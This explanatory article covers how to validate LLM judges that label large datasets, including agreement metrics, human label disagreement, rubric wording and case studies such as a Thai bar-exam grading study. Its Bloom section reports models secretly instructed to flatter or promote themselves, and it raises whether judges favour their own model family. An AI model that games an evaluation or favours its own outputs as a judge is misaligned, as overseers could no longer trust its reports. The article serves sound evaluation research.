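# Using LLM judges on datasets too large for people to review

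## LLM judges and the case for using them at scale

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, label or compare items against a stated criterion, which is a single quality such as factual accuracy or tone. The items are usually text, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or a whole conversation. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the ordinary case as ŷ = J(x, C), where the judge J takes an item x and some context C (instructions, a scoring guide, perhaps a reference answer) and returns a verdict ŷ. The judge can use only these inputs and what it learned in training. If a coding assistant reports in a transcript that its tests passed, a judge reading the transcript cannot check whether they did.

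The verdict usually takes one of three forms:

- **Pass or fail:** does this answer contain a factual error?
- **A score:** how considerate is the tone, from 1 to 10?
- **A choice between two answers:** which is better, A or B? Most prompts also allow a tie.

These forms do not always convert cleanly into one another. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Comparing every pair also takes many more judgments as systems are added, since ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

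People turned to LLM judges because human readers are slow and older automatic metrics handle varied wording poorly. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count how many words a text shares with a reference text, which is little help when a good answer could be worded in many ways. Human readers can judge such answers.

A hypothetical company has logs of 200,000 chatbot conversations. For each one, it wants to know whether the chatbot refused the request, whether it made a factual error, and whether its tone was considerate. At five minutes a conversation, one person would need about 16,700 hours, or nearly nine working years at 1,880 hours a year, and each conversation would get only one opinion. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid their human labellers around $35 an hour. At that rate, the review would cost about $580,000.

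An LLM judge costs far less than human review. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, paid about $157 for at least 50,000 verdicts, or a third of a cent or less per verdict. They judged single exchanges, and whole conversations would cost more. Even at ten times the price per verdict, 600,000 labels (three criteria for each conversation) would cost less than $20,000.

### What the argument needs

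A low price is a reason to want the judge's labels to be good enough. It is no evidence that they are. To use them in place of human ones, the company has to accept four premises:

1. There is a definite human judgement that the judge's label stands for.
2. On a sample that people have also labelled, the judge's labels match theirs.
3. The match carries over to the items nobody has read.
4. The errors that remain do not distort the result that someone draws from the labels.

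An item's reference label is the human judgement on it. The labelled sample is the set of items that have both a reference label and a judge label.

Most published work focuses on whether LLM judges match human labels and largely takes the rest of the case for them for granted. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, find that early studies validated LLM judges mainly by correlating their scores with existing human scores. They object that the human scores may be unsound, because researchers often gave annotators vague instructions or no definition of the quality they were rating. If three careful readers cannot agree on what "considerate" means, a judge's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that it measures considerateness.

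Whether the company can generalize from the conversations its staff label to the ones nobody reads depends on how it picks the sample. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The Network's ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. If the company's staff label 300 conversations that happen to be short and in English, they learn only how the judge does on short English conversations. Labelling a random sample of all 200,000 would let them estimate how it does on the rest.

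### The 2023 study behind "over 80% agreement"

The most often cited figure for agreement between LLM judges and human labels comes from Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with ten in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and roleplay. Six models answered the questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, also compared the answers, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. If its two verdicts conflicted, the pair counted as a tie.

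Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen labeller gave the same vote on a randomly chosen question. On first-turn answers the results were:

| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only those where both sides picked a winner | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| All, including ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The "over 80%" figure applies to the 859 of 1,343 comparisons where both GPT-4 and the labeller had a clear favourite. Across all 1,343, they agreed 66% of the time. The other half of the claim, that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, holds in both rows.

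That comparison makes the judge look slightly better than it is, as Zheng and colleagues point out in an appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A fairer ceiling is how often an individual labeller agreed with the majority vote, which was 90% excluding ties.

GPT-4's agreement with the labellers also depended on which models were being compared, ranging from about 70% when two were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. The six models included both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, a small model without chat training, so some of the comparisons were easy. A team choosing between two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%. Each verdict in the study was also a single overall judgement covering accuracy, relevance and creativity. Since a judge can do well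 on one criterion and badly on another, the overall 85% agreement is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 spotted factual errors.

These results are dated, since nobody would choose the GPT-4 of early 2023 as a judge today. In a recent re-test with much less encouraging results, Han and Kim had five current models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Median agreement with the users' votes was 0.22 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The rankings of the nine chatbots depended heavily on the judge, with correlations to the human ranking from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order.

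The re-test doesn't show that judges have gotten worse. Each pair had a single vote from an anonymous user, which is a much noisier target than a panel of paid graduate students. Han and Kim also dropped pairs that the user had called a tie but kept the judges' ties (12% to 22% of verdicts), each of which counted as a miss. GPT-6 Luna, the worst performer, ran with its reasoning turned off. Still, the re-test shows that the 2023 figure can't be cited as evidence for a different judge on different data.

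### Three uses, and the errors that matter for each

Whether the leftover errors distort the result depends on the kind of result. The positive label is the one whose frequency someone wants to know, which here is "contains a factual error". The base rate is the share of items in the dataset that are actually positive. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the judge labels positive, and specificity is the share of actual negatives that it labels negative.

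Suppose 10,000 of the company's 200,000 conversations contain a factual error, a base rate of 5%, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Judge: error | Judge: no error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Really an error** | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **Really no error** | 19,000 | 171,000 | 190,000 |
| **Total** | 28,000 | 172,000 | 200,000 |

The judge is right on 180,000 conversations. This is 90% raw agreement, better than the famous 2023 figure.

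**Estimating a rate.** The judge flags 28,000 conversations, so the company would report an error rate of 14% when the truth is 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces this bias to the two kinds of mistake. The rate one should expect from the judge is

sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate),

which here is 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14. Most of the 14% comes from the second term, because true negatives are so common that even a small error rate among them produces a lot of false flags. Had the judge missed 1,000 errors and wrongly flagged 1,000 clean conversations, the mistakes would have cancelled and the rate would have been exactly right. For this use the company needs to know how the errors balance, and raw agreement cannot tell it.

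**Comparing systems.** Suppose the company tests a second chatbot whose true error rate is 10%. The same judge would report 18%. Both reported rates are much too high, but the judge still ranks the chatbots correctly, with a gap of 4 points instead of 5. A judge that can't measure an error rate accurately can therefore still pick the better chatbot, provided it errs in the same way on both. Sometimes a judge favors one system over another. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

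A high correlation between the judge's ranking and a human ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it can hide errors among the top few systems, which are usually the ones people are choosing between. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, points out that adding more systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the top few apart.

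A decision about a single item depends on that item's own label. For example, the company may want to write to every user who received false information. Only 9,000 of the 28,000 conversations on its list belong there, about one in three, and the list misses another 1,000 users who should get a letter. Good evidence on the overall rate or on the ranking of chatbots would not reveal these errors.

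A single study can need all these kinds of evidence. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports rank correlation because its main purpose is to rank systems. It also reports the average distance between judge and human grades, since a judge that is always two points too strict can still correlate highly with human graders. It checks agreement on pass or fail separately because a high correlation does not guarantee agreement at the pass threshold.

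### A safety evaluation at scale: Bloom

The company's problem is more acute for safety researchers, who want to know how often a model does something its developers never want it to do. In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool for measuring this (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). A researcher writes a description of a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, and a model then plays the user, or simulates the software tools, in a conversation with the model under test. A judge reads the transcript and scores how present the behaviour is from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

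The first published results covered four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of behaviour and model. This produced 19,200 transcripts, some of which had 15 turns.

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same ones. They compared the scores using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores order the items. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With the same instructions, GPT-5 reached only 0.47 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B 0.23, according to the chart in Anthropic's announcement. Part of that spread probably comes from the prompts, which the team had refined by looking at the Claude models' mistakes.

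A correlation of 0.86 is good, but it shows that the judge and the humans rank transcripts similarly, while Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would keep much the same correlation but raise that share a lot. The team seems to have seen this, because they also compared the scores after grouping them into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most consistently on the low and high groups. In the few cases where one scored a transcript low and the other scored it high, the team found no systematic error, only things like heavy jargon and borderline behaviour.

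They also tested whether Bloom could tell systems apart. They gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways, such as flattering or promoting themselves, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the team read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This is decent evidence for using Bloom to compare models that differ a lot, but weaker evidence for using it to measure small gaps between developers' models. The choice of judge is also a problem for those closer comparisons, because Claude Opus 4.1 judged the published benchmark and Claude models had the lowest rates overall. Claude models may well have behaved best, but one correlation pooled over 40 transcripts cannot rule out that the judge is easier on its own family.

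Bloom is still in use. Anthropic has since combined it with Petri, its broader tool for exploring model behaviour, and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the judge still gives a score from 1 to 10, and users choose the judge model. Correlations in the original check ranged from 0.23 to 0.86, so users have reason to check the model they choose.

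The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, so each had three or four on average. That is enough to tell a promising judge from a very poor one, but too few to show whether the judge recognises sycophancy well and blackmail badly. Gupta and colleagues do expect Bloom to work better for some tasks than others. They recommend it for subjective behaviours such as sycophancy and bias, and advise against relying on it to check whether a mathematical solution is right or a program works. The company with 200,000 conversations therefore has reason to expect more trouble with factual errors than with tone.

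## Defining the criterion and the human judgement behind it

To find out whether a judge really does worse on factual errors than on tone, the company needs reference labels, and who should produce them depends on the criterion. Almost anyone can tell whether a chatbot refused a request, once the company has decided whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. Spotting a wrong drug dose takes a pharmacist, or at least someone with a reliable source open. But a pharmacist's opinion carries no special weight on tone. For that criterion, the company presumably cares how its users feel, so it should ask people who resemble them.

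The choice of annotators often gets little thought. Chehbouni and colleagues cite interviews with people who evaluate language systems, which revealed confusion about what expertise annotators need and a habit of reusing benchmarks from other tasks. A team that reuses a benchmark's labels also accepts someone else's choice of annotators.

### How many labels, and what to do when they conflict

A single label per item may reflect one person's quirks. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, simulated this problem with artificial raters whose opinions varied widely. Decisions to allow or remove an item based on one rating differed from the whole simulated population's decision on 30% of items. Using three ratings per item instead of one also helped more in picking a good judge than changing the agreement measure did. The 30%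 depends on how much disagreement the team built into the simulation, and the company should see far less disagreement on something as plain as refusals. For tone, three labels per conversation seems a sensible minimum.

Someone then has to combine several labels into one, usually by voting or averaging. Both methods lose information. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, uses the majority vote among physicians. Han and Kim (2026) tested judges on 799 of its items in *Agreement Without Alignment*. About 145 were excluded from the comparison with people, nearly all because the physicians had tied. The judges' score therefore came from the items that physicians found easier to agree on. Averaging keeps every item but can produce a score that reflects no rater's view. For example, ratings of 1, 7 and 8 average to 5.3, which suggests a middling answer.

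Discussing disagreements is slower, but more useful early on. The labellers work out why they disagreed on each item and add a rule to the written instructions. If they just argue until the most senior person wins, the labels will be consistent, but the company still won't know how to label the next hard case.

### Human agreement as the yardstick

If two careful people working from the same instructions agree on tone 75% of the time, a judge that agrees with each of them 75% of the time is about as good as a third person. Expecting 95% would mean expecting the judge to predict individual quirks. On refusals, where people might agree 98% of the time, 90% is a poor result for a judge. The company needs to know how often people agree on each criterion before it can interpret the judge's agreement rate.

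Low agreement between human labellers can have several causes, and the percentage alone doesn't show which one applies, so the cause should be found before anyone uses the figure as a target. The criterion may be unclear, so one labeller counts "I can't help with that, but here is a number to call" as a refusal and another doesn't. Labellers may understand the criterion the same way but differ in their values, for instance over whether blunt honesty is considerate. Or a labeller may have been tired and clicked through the last fifty items.

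Some simple checks help to separate the causes of disagreement between labellers. The company can slip a few conversations back into the queue weeks later and see whether people give them the same labels. Someone who changes their labels was either careless or had no settled view. If people are consistent with themselves but not with each other, the company can ask for their reasons. If they were answering different questions, it should rewrite the criterion and have them label again. Disagreement that remains after a clear rewrite is probably a difference of values. More labelling won't remove it, so the company has to decide whose view the judge should represent.

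Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often lack a settled view. Their argument is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, but they extend it to evaluation. They start from 1960s survey research, in which people asked the same political question twice, months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers. People asked an unfamiliar question may answer just to be cooperative, or improvise a view from whatever comes to mind. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

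That is a large effect, though it doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. Removing raters also changes whose judgements count, and a person who wavers on a hard question may be noticing a real difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry mostly about value-laden or abstract criteria such as harmfulness and emotional support, and "considerate" surely belongs with those. They also point out that raters may interpret the same criterion differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Repeat labelling can't catch this, because each person can be consistent while rating a different quality.

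### Labels that match but measure something else

Even high agreement among human raters doesn't guarantee that their labels reflect the intended criterion. Suppose everyone on the panel marks long, apologetic replies as considerate. A judge that rewards length and apologies will match their labels very well, but the company will be precisely measuring those features instead of how considerate the replies are.

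This is why Chehbouni and colleagues object to validating judges by their correlation with existing human scores. Measurement theory calls such evidence convergent validity, and it works only if the human scores measured the intended quality. Checking that requires separating the everyday concept, its exact definition, the scoring procedure and the scores. For the company, the concept is considerateness, and the definition might be "acknowledges the difficulty the user describes, and does not blame or mock them". The procedure is the question that labellers see, and the scores are their labels. Someone at the company should read a few dozen conversations scored as considerate and a few dozen that were not, and check that the two groups differ in the ways the definition describes, and not mainly in length.

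Chehbouni and colleagues show how easily a criterion's definition can be changed or dropped, using SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings that many researchers have used to test judges. Its annotators saw five summaries at a time and rated fluency from 1 to 5. They were told to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later team asked its judge for a score from 1 to 3 and added spelling, punctuation and word choice to the definition. Another reused the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third gave no definition and, in one version, only asked which of two summaries was more fluent.

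These mismatches don't prove that the judges' scores were bad. If the scores still correlated with the human ones, the judges must have picked up something that the annotators were rating. But scores based on a vague sense that a summary is good would also correlate, so the correlation alone can't show that the judges were rating fluency.

### The Thai bar examination

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of human disagreement with a traceable cause. Three examiners with Thai Bar Council training and 26 models graded the same 15 essays, written by five candidates who answered three questions each. Every grader had the question, the official answer and the official grading regulation. The examiners did not confer beforehand, because the team wanted to measure the disagreement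 that a benchmark inherits when it relies on a single expert.

The regulation sorts essays by whether the final answer is right and by how good the reasoning is. A right answer with unusable reasoning earns 0 to 1 points out of 10, and a right answer with good reasoning earns 7 to 8. Three of the candidates reached the right conclusion in a company-law question without naming Section 1023/1, an exception for people who act in good faith. The official answer treats that section as decisive. The regulation has no rule for a correct answer that leaves out a decisive section, and the examiners split:

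| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The graders all identified the missing section but put the omission in different categories. Every written justification from the three models in the table mentioned it.

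The bar examiners' agreement across all 15 essays was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa but handles more than two raters. Without the three disputed essays, it was 0.73, about the same as the 0.79 for the three models. A team that had only the overall figure might have concluded that its examiners couldn't grade reliably and retrained or replaced them, when it only needed to add one rule.

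Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 22 of the 26 models as agreeing with examiners B and C, because they averaged at least 5 on the disputed essays. Three others averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only the small GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, giving two of the essays 1 and 0.5 but the third 5.5. The 22 included models of every size, vendor and price tier, so using a better model wouldn't have reproduced examiner A's judgement.

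Saying that the 22 models followed the "majority reading" slightly overstates their agreement with it. The majority is two people out of three, B and C, and neither gave any of these essays less than 6. Only 16 of the 22 models averaged within B and C's range of 6 to 8. On the first essay, the three models in the table rated the reasoning "acceptable", a category between the examiners' "unusable" and "good". GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with the majority for a poor reason, since it noted in its justifications that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then gave full credit for the conclusion. The lean towards the majority is hard to dismiss as chance across so many models, but the study can't show how often it would occur elsewhere because these results come from three essays about one question.

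Over the 15 essays, the three models in the table had an alpha of 0.77 with each other, about double the examiners' figure. Much of that gap comes from the models leaning the same way on three essays, so it doesn't show that they are more reliable graders. A team that picks whichever judge agrees best with the examiners' average will reject any judge that grades as A does, although nothing in the data shows that A is wrong. Only whoever owns the regulation can settle whether A is wrong, by writing the missing rule.

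### Items with more than one defensible label

Nobody can write a rule for every case. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater could reasonably give an item more than one label, which is different from two raters disagreeing. For example, one person reading "Well, that was brave of you" in a chat log could find it kind or sarcastic, depending on context that the log doesn't contain. A vague definition can also leave a rater with more than one reasonable label.

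Most labelling tasks make people pick one label even when several seem right, and this loses information that collecting more labels can't recover. For example, half the labellers might find one reply clearly considerate and the other half find it clearly inconsiderate, while every labeller finds a second reply arguable and chooses more or less at random. Both replies come out at 50–50. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the underlying opinions can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions tell labellers what to do when several labels seem right.

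A forced choice can also lead a team to pick the wrong judge. Suppose the company has 100 labelled conversations, 70 with a clear tone and 30 that are arguable. Its staff tend to label the arguable ones "considerate". Judge X gets all 70 clear cases right but labels the arguable ones "inconsiderate". Judge Y gets 10 of the clear cases wrong but tends to label the arguable ones "considerate", as the staff do.

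| | Clear cases matched (of 70) | Arguable cases matched (of 30) | Raw agreement | Indefensible labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Judge X** | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| **Judge Y** | 60 | 30 | 90% | 10 |

The company would choose Y, even though only Y makes real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, judges selected through validation with forced choices performed 31% worse than those selected with the researchers' own method.

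In their most striking example, about toxic comments, Mistral Small was the best of eight judges by their method and second worst by the standard one. This result depends on a guess. The comments had only forced-choice labels, so the team had to assume how often a rater who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In a version with five judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most consistent decisions when the team set that share at 20% or below, and Mistral Small did at 30% and 40%. The example is good evidence that the choice of judge can depend on something the labels don't record, but weaker evidence about which of the two models was better.

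Their remedy is to ask both people and the judge for every label they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option also works if the instructions say to use it whenever both answers are defensible. Whoever uses the labels then decides how to treat the arguable cases. A company looking for users who deserve an apology can include those cases. If it wants a rate, reporting that 6% of replies were clearly inconsiderate and another 4% arguably so is more honest than giving a single number.

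### Writing the judge's instructions

The judge should get the same definition as the labellers, including the rules they added after arguing about hard cases. It usually helps to ask about one criterion per call. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance, and often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt. Han and Kim summarise work by Huynh and colleagues on essay scoring and instruction following, which found that separate calls, added context and representative examples tended to raise agreement with people, while more complex scoring guides lowered it. For the company, the best examples are probably borderline conversations that its labellers have already settled, since a judge can usually classify the obvious ones without examples.

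Small details of a criterion's wording can flip the judge's verdict. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Han and Kim tested it on a made-up response containing only such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. Phrasing the question positively ("does the response ask for more information?") avoids this error, and code can then reverse the answer.

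**Scale.** If the judge gives a score, the range of the scale can have some effect on how closely its scores match people's. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 graduate students and six models rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the models' average score and the people's was measured by intraclass correlation, which falls when scores differ in size, even if they put the items in the same order. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Raters could use fractions, so the experiment tested the numerical range, not the number of available options.

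A range of 0 to 5 is a reasonable default, but agreement depended much more on the task than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement ranged from 0.52 for open-ended chatbot answers to 0.91 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Agreement was slightly higher on 0–10 for the chatbot answers and on 0–100 for the sentence pairs. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so differences of a few hundredths may well be noise. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also no longer current. Whichever scale is chosen, the scores should be checked to see whether the judge uses more than a few points on it. In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5.

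For detecting factual errors, the evidence given to the judge matters far more than the rating scale. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Declining to guess would have been right if the passages had no answer, and a judge that saw only the reply passed it in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the error.

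On a larger benchmark, Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources, barely better than guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The judges' prices differed at least tenfold, but using a more expensive one did not make up for the missing sources.

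Giving the judge more material can backfire. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct reference summary next to the original news article, it removed 82% of the article's gain in precision, which is the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error. Presumably the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. Showing only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the sensitivity that the whole source gave. These exact figures deserve some caution, because the team, which works at the company Hosho, wrote down numerical predictions before its experiments and only 32 of the 81 it tested met the standard set for them. The basic gain from showing the source is much too large for those misses to cast doubt on it.

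If the company's chatbot answers questions about refunds, both the judge and the people writing the reference labels need the refund policy that was in force when the chatbot answered. Without it, both will pass the same plausible errors, and the judge's agreement with the labels will look excellent.

### Clarifying a rubric without asking people

A rubric is a written scoring guide. When several judges disagree about an item, the rubric may be ambiguous. A model could find and rewrite the ambiguous parts, which might improve the instructions without new human labels.

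In October 2026 Han and Kim tested the idea with five judges from three providers. They split each rubric into small clauses, found the ones the judges disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses. They used human labels only to measure the results.

Rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with each other on the SummEval news summaries. Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.069, from 0.58 to 0.65, while the control rewrites had almost no effect, so targeting the disputed clauses clearly mattered. But the judges' agreement with the expert ratings, measured by rank correlation, barely changed (−0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). Neither kind of agreement clearly improved on HealthBench or on a set of ordinary dialogues. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after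 the targeted rewrites than after the control rewrites, though each difference could be chance.

For example, suppose a rubric asks for "important" information and the five judges disagree about whether a quotation counts. A model rewrites the rubric to exclude quotations, and all five judges then agree. If the experts had been counting quotations, the judges now agree on the wrong answer. The rewriting model couldn't detect this because its input didn't include the experts' view.

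The test is limited because three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, and the HealthBench edits changed criteria covering only 15% of the items. Han and Kim also caution that failing to detect a change does not prove there was none. Still, the result fits the Thai study, where models agreed closely with each other on a point the examiners disputed. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find the unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. The company could do this by running several judges on a few hundred conversations and giving its labellers the ones on which the judges disagree.

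## Measuring a judge's agreement and bias on a labelled sample

Suppose the company's staff label 1,000 randomly chosen conversations for factual errors and find errors in 50 of them. An LLM judge labels the same 1,000 conversations and flags 30, of which 10 contain an error.

| | Judge: error | Judge: no error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Really an error** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Really no error** | 20 | 930 | 950 |
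| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two labels match:

raw agreement = (10 + 930) / 1,000 = 94%.

The judge scored well on this sample but found only 10 of the 50 errors, a sensitivity of 20%. A judge that never flagged anything would score 95%, because 95% of the items have no error. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google warned businesses in October 2026 that a lenient judge looks accurate while missing the errors when most of the test items are fine.

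Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. The judge labels 3% of conversations as errors and the staff label 5%, so pₑ = 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.923. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.22. The judge that never flags anything gets exactly 0.

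Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is (0.20 + 0.979) / 2 = 0.59 for this judge, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Unlike kappa, it doesn't depend on the base rate. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity always has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, but its kappa is 0.80 when half the items are bad and 0.43 when 5% are. A team that adds known errors to its test sample will therefore report a much higher kappa than the judge would get on ordinary conversations.

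Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that this is the right measure for choosing a judge that will compare systems. The reason follows from the formula for the rate a judge reports, which can be rearranged as

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × base rate.

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two chatbots, the measured difference between their error rates is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. The judge above has a J of 0.18, so a true difference of 5 percentage points would be measured as about 0.9 points. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

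Balanced accuracy can still make a judge look better than it is when positives are rare. The earlier judge whose 28,000 flags were mostly false alarms has a balanced accuracy of 0.90. Publishing the four cells of the table is safest, because readers can calculate every other figure from them.

### Scores, and more than two raters

For scores, correlation is the right measure only if the order of the items is all that matters. Say people score five conversations 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for considerate tone, and the judge scores each one two points higher. The correlation is a perfect 1. Krippendorff's alpha also takes account of the size of the scores:

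α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two labels in the whole pool. With squared differences as the measure of disagreement, Dₒ is 4 and Dₑ is about 6.67, so alpha is 0.40. If the company wants to read the least considerate conversations first, the correlation of 1 is the relevant figure. For the share above a cut-off, as in Bloom, it needs alpha or a direct check at that cut-off.

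Alpha allows more than two raters and can be calculated even when some of them skipped items. It can also treat a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 10, whereas the basic version of kappa counts both equally.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. It used three benchmarks of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled by human preference, JudgeBench has 350 labelled by which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

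A good rank on one benchmark often didn't carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between some pair of benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on every benchmark.

Some of this movement means little, because the kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, and Llama, in fifth place, was only 0.03 above the judge in fifteenth. But on JudgeBench the kappas run from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama scored 0.28. It predicted people's preferences about as well as most other judges but was far worse at telling a correct answer from an incorrect one. For a company worried about factual errors, a good score on a preference benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will catch them.

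The main result is that raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark. The gap averaged about 39 points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. On MT-Bench it ranged from 34 to 41 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51.

### Where the gap comes from

Norman and colleagues put the gap down to chance. MT-Bench has three roughly balanced labels (A, B and tie), so they take chance agreement to be about one third, and they write that raw agreement of 80% to 85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. The arithmetic doesn't work. With chance agreement of one third, 85% gives

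κ = (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77.

Correcting 85% agreement for chance gives 0.48 only if chance agreement is about 71%, which is impossible if the human labels are evenly split three ways. Skewed labels raise chance agreement, which is why it was 92% in the company's sample, but these figures imply that balanced labels raise it.

A better explanation is that the two figures cover different items. The paper's raw agreement figure excludes every item that people called a tie. The paper mentions no such exclusion for kappa, which it computes against the benchmark's human labels, and those labels include ties.

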